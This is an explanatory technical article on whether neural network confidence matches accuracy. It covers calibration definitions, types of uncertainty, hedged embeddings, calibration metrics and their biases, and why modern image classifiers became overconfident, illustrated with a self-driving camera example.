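# Calibrated uncertainty in deep learning: hedged instance embeddings and whether neural network confidence matches accuracy

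## What it means for a network's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probability a forecaster attaches to its answers and how often those answers are right. If it rains on about 80% of the days for which a weather service forecast an 80% chance of rain, the service is well calibrated at that level. In deep learning, the forecaster is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers fit the weights to labelled examples until the network maps an input such as a photograph to an output such as the name of an object. Networks that sort inputs into classes normally attach a probability to each answer, and calibration researchers study whether those probabilities match how often the answers are right.

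The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. In 15 of them, the forecast probability of rain was between 40% and 49%. It rained on 8 of those 15 occasions, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

Software in a car has to make predictions too, like the forecaster. For example, when a camera picks up a pale shape at the edge of the lane, the software has to classify it as a plastic bag, a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

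### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for the bag, 1.0 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the cone. The exponentials are roughly 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, which sum to about 11.2, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network's answer is "bag". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the convention of taking the largest probability as the network's confidence, which here is 0.66.

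Only the differences between logits affect the confidence, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Doubling all three keeps "bag" in first place but raises the confidence to 0.86. A network can therefore give the same answers, with the same accuracy, at very different confidence depending on the scale of its logits.

We can read these numbers as probabilities mostly because of how engineers train the network. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true class. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a population of inputs whose true class probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected loss on that population reaches its minimum only if the model outputs exactly those three numbers. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern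 Neural Networks* that this guarantee holds only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data. Real networks are trained on finite data, which they can overfit, and their form may not suit the problem.

Softmax also has a more basic limit. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so the network has to divide all of the probability among the classes it was trained on. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a photograph of a cactus and can only label it a cat or a dog. The same classifier may output 0.5 and 0.5 for a picture that plainly contains both animals, so an even split may not indicate uncertainty.

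### The definition

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the network's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. In the camera example, the network's answer should be right in 66% of the frames where its top probability was 0.66.

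The definition requires confidence to match accuracy for every p, not only on average. A network is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Suppose a network gives half its answers with confidence 0.7 and the other half with 0.9, and is right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.8, so it is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, but it is badly miscalibrated because its confidence is off by 0.2 at both levels.

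A single answer cannot show whether a network is calibrated. The answer is either right or wrong, so only a confidence of 0 or 1 could match it exactly, as Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Anecdotes about confident mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, print a photograph that an image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence, but even a calibrated classifier would get about one in six answers wrong at that confidence. Showing overconfidence requires many answers and a way to summarize them. The expected calibration error (ECE) does this by grouping answers of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

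Grouping predictions can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the camera's answers at confidence 0.8 are right 90% of the time in daylight and 70% of the time at dusk, and the two conditions are equally common. The network is then calibrated at 0.8 overall, but underconfident in daylight and overconfident at dusk. Lane describes a diagram that splits each group of predictions to reveal such differences. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the related point that a patient wants to know how reliable a medical test is in her case, which she cannot learn from its average reliability.

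### The top answer and the other answers

In the running example, the 24% for "pedestrian" should matter more to the driver than the 66% for "bag", but the definition above constrains only the 66%. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) gives the example of a prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Calibration of the top answer guarantees that top answers given 40% confidence are right 40% of the time, but it doesn't guarantee that the other two classes are each correct 30% of the time.

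A stronger definition requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Among all inputs that receive the list $s$, each class $k$ should occur with frequency $s_k$. Classwise calibration is an intermediate standard that checks the probabilities for each class separately. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the three definitions as increasingly strict, but note that predictions can pass the classwise test and still fail the test of the top answer. They construct 40 predictions that are classwise calibrated, although the answers given with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. Researchers most often test the top answer alone, partly because some classifiers output nothing else. Lane warns that this may not be enough in safety-critical uses, where a less likely outcome can have severe consequences.

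### Accuracy is a separate property

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, as when it is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. A network can be much more accurate than this and still be poorly calibrated. If it is right 95% of the time but attaches 99.9% confidence to every answer, its confidence implies 10 errors over 10,000 frames, when it actually makes 500. Its confidence is therefore a worse guide to how often it is wrong. Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared two networks on a standard image collection. The confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

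A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If 60% of the shapes at the roadside are bags, software that ignores the camera and always answers "bag, 60%" is perfectly calibrated under the top-answer definition. It lacks what forecasters call sharpness or refinement, which requires giving different probabilities to inputs from different classes. A good network should separate bags from people as well as the images allow and report its remaining uncertainty accurately.

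### Doubt from the input and doubt from ignorance

That remaining doubt has at least two sources. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of two handwritten digits side by side. The right-hand digit is clearly a 7, but most of the left-hand one is covered, and the visible part could belong to a 1 or a 4. This doubt is called aleatoric uncertainty. It lies in the input, so more training images would not remove it. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, and its aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera.

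A network trained only on dog breeds has epistemic uncertainty about a sharp, well-lit photograph of a heron. The picture is fine, but the network lacks the relevant experience, which training on herons would supply. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, a 2016 paper, tested this situation with dogs as the known classes and other images as the unknown ones.

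Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance can produce the same number, so a single probability, even a calibrated one, does not show which kind a model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is at 50–50 on both, but a dictionary resolves only the second. They also calculate that the probability of heads is one half whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is completely unknown and averaged over.

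Softmax confidence reflects uncertainty from overlapping classes better than uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn to output intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, as with a digit between a 1 and a 7, but nothing in the layer itself lowers the confidence when a digit network receives a picture of clothing. In practice, softmax confidence still separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99% across image collections and network designs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Methods built for the purpose typically added only 1% to 5%. An earlier paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in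 Neural Networks* (2016), similarly concluded that softmax probabilities help to tell the two groups apart but should not be read directly as confidence.

Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. The textbook test is whether more data would remove the doubt, but "more data" is ambiguous. More training images do not help with a blurred shape at 80 metres, though a second camera might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this and conclude that the labels depend on the setting, since two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate completely once the model receives another. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of model, because a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise.

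Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict. In their example, a learner has narrowed a coin down to two candidates, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

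Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case that fits neither category. In a driving version of it, every training example comes from one road, where the labels are coin flips, and the label on a second road depends on a fact that data from the first road never shows. The uncertainty about the second road is pure ignorance. A single observation there would remove it, but no amount of data from the first road would. The case is artificial, but a car that has only driven in dry weather is in a somewhat similar position with respect to snow. The two terms are still useful for asking what causes the uncertainty, though not every case has a single answer.

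### When the output is a position

Some vision systems compare images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A face-recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data, and the car may need to determine whether the person stepping out from behind a van is the one it detected a second ago. For these tasks, engineers use an embedding, a network that maps each image to a vector, or point in space, so that similar images are close together. To verify a face, the system measures the distance between two photographs' points and declares a match if it is small. To retrieve images, it returns the nearest neighbours of the query. Oh and colleagues note that the distance is often also used as the confidence in the match. Calibration here means that of all pairs given a match probability of 0.9, nine in ten match.

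Clean images of "17" and "47" form separate clusters, but the image with the half-covered digit gets only one point. If that point lies among the 17s, its distance to a clean "17" is small, so the system finds a confident match, as if nothing had covered the digit. A point halfway between the clusters is far from both plausible answers and may sit among images of some third number. No single point can represent "17 or 47", but a probabilistic embedding can, because it represents the image as a distribution over positions and can put some weight on each cluster. The hedged instance embedding (HIB) of Oh and colleagues is built on this idea.

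### Shift, and what a machine does with a probability

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained on dry summer streets might be used in sleet, and the test sets that Minderer and colleagues used included blurred photographs and cartoons of familiar objects. Calibration always refers to some population of inputs, so confidence that matched accuracy on the first population may not match it on the second.

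A machine that acts on what it perceives needs calibrated confidence because its decisions depend on the probability as well as the class name. Under the standard rule set out by Silva Filho and colleagues, the probability threshold for acting is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping for a bag, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. But if an overconfident network gives "bag" 99.9%, at most 0.1% is left for "pedestrian" and the car drives on, even if 5% of the objects it labels this confidently are not bags. A confident error also fails to trigger safeguards that rely on the network being unsure. Guo and colleagues want a car to rely more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure, and Minderer and colleagues want doubtful medical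 images to go to a physician. Kendall and Gal, referring to a fatal assisted-driving crash in 2016, argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to its mistaken perception.

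## How calibration is measured

To test a network's calibration, engineers run it on labelled inputs that it did not see in training. For each input they record the network's confidence and whether its answer was right. Suppose the car's camera network labels 100 roadside shapes, with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
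| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. For a perfectly calibrated network, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the point at 0.55 lies on the diagonal, but the points at 0.75 and 0.95 lie below it, so the network is overconfident at those two levels.

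Networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so there is normally no group of answers at exactly 0.95 to average over. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ they compute $\text{acc}(B_m)$, the fraction of its answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$, their mean confidence. Lane advises plotting each bin at its mean confidence rather than its centre, because the answers may bunch at one end. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few answers.

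The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the camera network this is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.05. On average, its confidence differs from its accuracy by five percentage points.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.07. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, a few answers can change it a lot. If the network gave two more answers, both wrong and both with confidence 0.65, the MCE would jump to 0.65.

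### Calibration and ranking

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a network's confidences are useful. The camera network was right on 76 of its 100 answers. Suppose an engineer replaces every confidence with 0.76. All the answers now fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.76, so the ECE and the MCE are both 0. But the new confidences are much less useful because they give no indication of which answers to doubt, whereas the original ones separated a group with 12% errors from a group with 45% errors.

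AUROC can measure how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones, as well as unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Here it is the chance that, in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the lower confidence, with ties counting as half. The camera network gave 24 wrong answers and 76 right ones, which makes 1,824 pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 981 of them, and the two are tied in 552, so the AUROC is (981 + 552/2) / 1,824, or 0.69. With the constant 0.76, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

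AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it at 0.69 but raises the ECE to 0.355. A good ranking is enough for an engineer who wants to send the ten most doubtful images to a human, but if a car compares the probability of a pedestrian with a threshold of 1%, the probability itself has to be right. Risk–coverage curves and R-AUROC, a version of AUROC for embeddings, also depend only on the ranking. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers a system keeps against the share of answers it keeps.

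*RCProb* (2026) gives a practical example of this loophole in its comparison of methods that reduce a large ensemble of decision trees to a simpler, readable model. One method, DFT, had the lowest ECE of the readable models because its mean confidence (0.723) was close to its accuracy (0.717). The paper's proposed method had a higher ECE, with a mean confidence of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.861, but it was far more accurate than DFT and scored much better on NLL and the Brier score, which evaluate the whole forecast.

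### NLL, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

Engineers usually train classifiers to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also works as a score on test data. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores. The camera network gave the shape a probability of 0.66 for "bag", 0.24 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "cone". If the shape is a bag, the NLL is 0.42 and the Brier score is 0.34² + 0.24² + 0.10² = 0.18. If it is a pedestrian, the NLL is 1.43 and the Brier score is 1.02.

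Both scores also work on the narrower question of whether the top answer is right. The Brier score is then the average of (confidence − 1)² for right answers and (confidence − 0)² for wrong ones. The next table applies all four measures to the 100 answers, with four different sets of confidences:

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95, 0.75, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.525 | 0.1685 |
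| Always 0.76 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.551 | 0.1824 |
| Original, halved | 0.355 | 0.69 | 0.785 | 0.2941 |
| Corrected (0.88, 0.70, 0.55) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.504 | 0.1653 |

The constant confidence of 0.76 ties with the corrected confidences for the best ECE, but its NLL and Brier score are worse than even the uncorrected network's.

NLL and the Brier score avoid the loophole because they are proper scoring rules. As *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) defines the term, a score is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Suppose an event has probability $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. Her expected Brier score is

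$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can influence only the first term, which is smallest when the reported probability $p$ equals the true probability $q$. The average absolute error looks similar but is not proper, because a forecaster can lower it by exaggerating. If $q$ is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

The two proper scores, NLL and Brier, differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.999 adds 6.9 to the NLL total but at most 1 to the Brier total. In the example, the six wrong answers at 0.95 account for about a third of the network's total NLL.

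Brier introduced his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and in 1973 Murphy split it into three parts, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts. Write $p_k$ for the confidence in group $k$, $a_k$ for the accuracy in that group, $n_k$ for its size and $a$ for the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

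The calibration part (Murphy's "reliability") is like ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is higher when the confidences sort the answers into groups with very different accuracy. The last part depends only on how often the answers are right. For the camera network the three parts are 0.0032, 0.0171 and 0.1824, and 0.0032 − 0.0171 + 0.1824 = 0.1685. The constant 0.76 has a calibration part of 0, but its resolution is also 0. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* credits Bröcker with proving in 2009 that every proper score splits in a similar way.

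### Why the estimate depends on the bins

The true ECE of a network is an average over all the inputs it might receive, so engineers can only estimate it from a test set. According to Minderer and colleagues, grouping different confidences into one bin biases the usual estimate downward, and having few answers in each bin biases it upward.

The estimate is too low when gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin, an error of binning that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also lists. For example, the network described earlier is right on 90% of its answers at confidence 0.7 and on 70% of those at 0.9. Ten equal bins separate the two groups, and the ECE is 0.2. With two equal bins, both groups fall between 0.5 and 1, so the gaps cancel and the ECE is 0.

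*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a case where ECE behaves even more awkwardly. A model predicts the probability that the answer to a question is yes. There are two equally common inputs, and the answer is always no for the first and always yes for the second. If the model outputs 0.5 for both, it is perfectly calibrated. If it outputs 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, its true ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. The binned estimate then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both outputs in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates them.

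The upward bias comes from chance. A perfectly calibrated network that gave the confidences in the first table would not get exactly 95%, 75% and 55% of its answers right in a sample of 100. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance deviations cannot cancel between bins. Such a network's average ECE, calculated from binomial probabilities, is about 0.05. The camera network's ECE of 0.05 is therefore no evidence that it is miscalibrated, and only a larger test set could show whether it is.

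Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating networks whose true calibration error they could compute. They fitted the simulations to the outputs of real image classifiers and used a squared version of the error. The standard estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was clearly above zero for perfectly calibrated networks, and the bias grew as calibration improved. In a separate simulation, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably with fewer than 500 test answers, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000.

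This bias can also distort comparisons between networks. Chance deviations are larger when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%, so a less accurate network tends to get a higher ECE even if it is equally well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared image classifiers from one family after correcting their average over- or underconfidence. The more accurate classifiers appeared better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins.

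*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that the number of bins did not change the ranking of correction methods when ECE was recomputed with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for networks that label every pixel of an image. Segmentation is a favourable case because each image supplies a prediction for every pixel, so chance deviations are probably small. The range of bin numbers was also fairly narrow.

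### Better estimates of the same error

One simple improvement is to choose bins that each hold the same number of answers. Image classifiers often give most of their answers with very high confidence, so with equal-width bins, nearly all the answers fall into the top bin and the few others are scattered over the rest. Roelofs and colleagues found that these equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width ones.

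A debiased estimator calculates how much of the measured error is due to chance and subtracts it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains a version from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). This version treats the accuracy in each bin as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean is the observed accuracy $a_k$ and whose variance is $a_k(1-a_k)/n_k$. It averages the ECE over many such draws, then subtracts the measured ECE to get the bias. For the camera network, correcting for this bias lowers the estimate from 0.05 to about 0.02.

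Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a "sweep" estimator that chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a network's accuracy does not fall as its confidence rises. For ten pairs of network and image dataset, they checked which of three correction methods came out best under each estimator. The sweep estimator led to the same choice as their best reference estimate in seven cases, compared with three for the standard ECE. For perfectly calibrated networks, however, the debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep.

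No estimator can be accurate for every possible network and data set. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem to this effect for the squared version of ECE. If a network's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, every estimator is wrong by about 0.125 or more on average for some data, no matter how large the test set. This is because accuracy could in principle swing between 0 and 1 over tiny differences in confidence, and a test set with one answer at each confidence would not show it.

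Their own measure, rankECE, avoids bins. It sorts the $n$ predictions by size and compares neighbours:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 or 0 for the outcome. If the network is calibrated, neighbouring errors $y_i - p_i$ are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If it is overconfident in some region, neighbouring errors tend to be negative together, which makes their products positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far short only if accuracy fluctuates greatly between nearby confidences. Chatterjee and Barber argue that such fluctuations are rare in ordinary classifiers.

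Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead measure calibration error by how much correcting the predictions improves them. In the camera example, the best correction lowers the Brier score from 0.1685 to 0.1653, and the difference of 0.0032 equals the calibration part of Murphy's split. They extend this idea to the ordinary, unsquared error and to many classes. They fit the correction on one part of the test data and measure the improvement on another, so that on average the result does not overstate the error. On their own benchmark, V-ECE was the most accurate of 5 estimators for many classes and among the most accurate of 17 for two classes. Unlike ECE, it also separates the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

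### Errors in particular classes

Class-wise ECE measures calibration against the classwise standard. It is the average of the ECEs for each class, using the probabilities a model gives a class even when that class is not its top answer.

Even an average over classes can hide poor calibration in the class that matters most. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that detect clinical conditions from several kinds of patient data. Calibration error was substantially higher for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, at every number of bins tried. An engineer most concerned with pedestrians should therefore report the error for that class separately. Object detectors need further measures, because they can misplace a box as well as mislabel it.

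### Distance from calibration

The two-input example suggests that ECE may be the wrong quantity to estimate. The outputs 0.499 and 0.501 are within 0.001 of a perfectly calibrated model, yet the true ECE is 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) developed an alternative, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated (0.001 in this example).

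This distance is hard to measure because it depends on which inputs the model could distinguish, and a list of predictions and outcomes does not contain that information. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that such a list determines the distance only to within a quadratic factor. Roughly, the same data may be consistent with a distance of 0.01 or 0.1.

The smooth calibration error is essentially the best available approximation. To see how it relates to ECE, suppose an auditor may multiply each error $y - p$ by a weight $w(p)$ between −1 and 1 and tries to make the average as large as possible:

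$$\max_{w}\; \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,w(p)\,(y - p)\,]\,\bigr|$$

If the auditor may use any weights, the maximum is the ECE. In the two-input example, she would choose −1 just below 0.5 and +1 just above it. The smooth calibration error only allows weights whose slope is at most 1. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, and the maximum falls to about 0.0005. Berta and colleagues describe a practical estimator by Błasiok and Nakkiran, often called smooth ECE. It replaces the bins with a moving weighted average and chooses the width automatically. It produces a reliability diagram and a number consistent with the distance from calibration.

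Gopalan and Hu prefer measures that change continuously, and question whether a large ECE matters if a tiny change in the predictions would remove it. But their survey also gives a reason to keep ECE, which is that it bounds the calibration decision loss. This loss is the most a decision-maker can lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of using them optimally, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. In the two-input example it must therefore be at least 0.249, although the smooth error is close to zero, because someone who treats a prediction of 0.501 as a coin flip misses that the outcome is always yes. The smooth error is thus better for judging how close a model is to being calibrated, while ECE is a better guide to what a user could lose by trusting it. Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a good measure should have, including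 usefulness for decisions and robustness to small changes, and report that no known measure has all four.

### Truthful measures

The constant 0.76 matched the corrected confidences on ECE, and a constant forecast can even score better than honest ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and reports them all is perfectly calibrated. But each of her forecasts is a different number, so ECE without bins compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and her ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Binning and smoothing reduce the honest forecaster's disadvantage, but Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing any set of forecasts with their average never raises the error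 on the standard measures, and often lowers it.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, introduced the requirement that honest forecasts have the lowest expected error. They found that all existing measures were far from meeting this requirement when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. Although a neural network has no motive to misreport, engineers who select or train networks by such a measure may end up with less honest confidences.

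For a fixed test set, Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that meets the requirement exactly. Averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary $q$ between 0 and 1, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all boundaries:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{p_i < q}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{p_i \ge q}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

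ATB's important change is that it does not divide by the number of predictions in each bin. As a result, chance adds the same amount to the expected error whatever the forecaster reports, so she cannot reduce that amount by merging her forecasts into one. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) makes an existing measure approximately truthful by subtracting an allowance for sampling error.

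A small ATB, like a small ECE, does not show that forecasts are informative. A constant forecast equal to the base rate is calibrated, so its ATB also approaches zero on a large sample. Because ATB is truthful, this constant forecast does not beat an honest and informative one, as it can under ECE.

### Which measure to report

Researchers disagree about whether ECE should remain the standard. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) calls it a poor metric and instead uses the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the errors in order of confidence and takes the range of the running total. The statistic needs no bins, and the paper cites a proof that it requires far fewer observations. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that ECE depends on the bins and can be deceptively low, but reports it anyway because it is easy to interpret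 and earlier work used it. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, suggests that ECE may be good enough for most applications. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps ECE but estimates it with the sweep method.

Researchers also disagree about proper scores. *RCProb* argues that they should be reported with ECE, since neither can replace the other. *h-calibration* (2025) objects that NLL and the Brier score do not directly reflect calibration, because they also depend on how well the network separates the classes. The worked example supports both points. The Brier score showed the problem with the constant 0.76, but only 0.0032 of the camera network's Brier score of 0.1685 came from miscalibration, so a more accurate network could easily get a better score with worse calibration.

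Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a straight line that predicts each network's NLL or Brier score from its error rate, then comparing how far each network fell above or below the line. The relationships between families of networks were largely the same as with ECE. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any one measure alone. When measures disagree, the first things to check are the number of test answers and the binning scheme, which readers can check only if the paper reports them along with its ECE.

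## Why image classifiers became overconfident, and whether they still are

In 2005, neural networks were among the best-calibrated classifiers. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning algorithms on eight two-class problems, such as telling the letters A–M from N–Z. Each model was trained on 4,000 cases and tested on thousands of others from the same source. The neural networks' reliability diagrams closely followed the diagonal, and correcting the probabilities after training helped slightly on only one of the eight problems. Boosted decision trees made too few predictions near 0 and 1, and naive Bayes classifiers made too many.

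These problems were small, with at most 200 numbers describing each case. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also trained networks of many sizes and plotted only the best-calibrated one for each problem. Their diagrams therefore show that a neural network could be well calibrated without correction, but not that a typical one was.

### The networks of 2017

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a modern 110-layer ResNet, which was overconfident. Both learned to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. Because the two networks differ in many ways, Guo and colleagues then varied four features of modern networks separately.

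The first two were depth and width. Adding layers to a ResNet raised ECE substantially, and keeping 14 layers but putting more filters in each also raised it. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.) Bigger networks tended to make fewer mistakes, so accuracy improved as calibration worsened. Even the smallest networks in these experiments were somewhat miscalibrated.

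Batch normalization, the third feature, rescales the signals inside a network, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse at both low and high learning rates.

The fourth was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. The best classifiers of 2015 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used about a tenth as much of it as those of earlier years. When Guo and colleagues increased the penalty on the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the point where accuracy was best. Engineers who choose weight decay by accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little for good calibration.

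Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that high capacity and weak regularization cause miscalibration, only that they are closely related to it. (Regularization means measures against overfitting, such as weight decay.) Their experiments changed one setting at a time, so they are better evidence than the comparison with LeNet, but they covered only a few network designs.

### How training raises confidence after the mistakes are gone

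The mechanism they propose starts late in training, when the network already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly. Correcting the remaining mistakes can do little to reduce the training NLL, but raising the confidence of correct answers still reduces it. For example, the network labelled the earlier photograph "bag" with a confidence of 0.66. If that is a training image of a bag, doubling the logits cuts its NLL from 0.42 to 0.15. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, and a network with more capacity can push them further.

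Doubling the logits makes the probabilities worse on new images. Suppose the test images with these logits are bags, pedestrians and cones in the proportions 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The original probabilities are then exactly right, and the average NLL is 0.85. Doubling the logits raises it to 1.01, because the pedestrians and cones get much lower probabilities.

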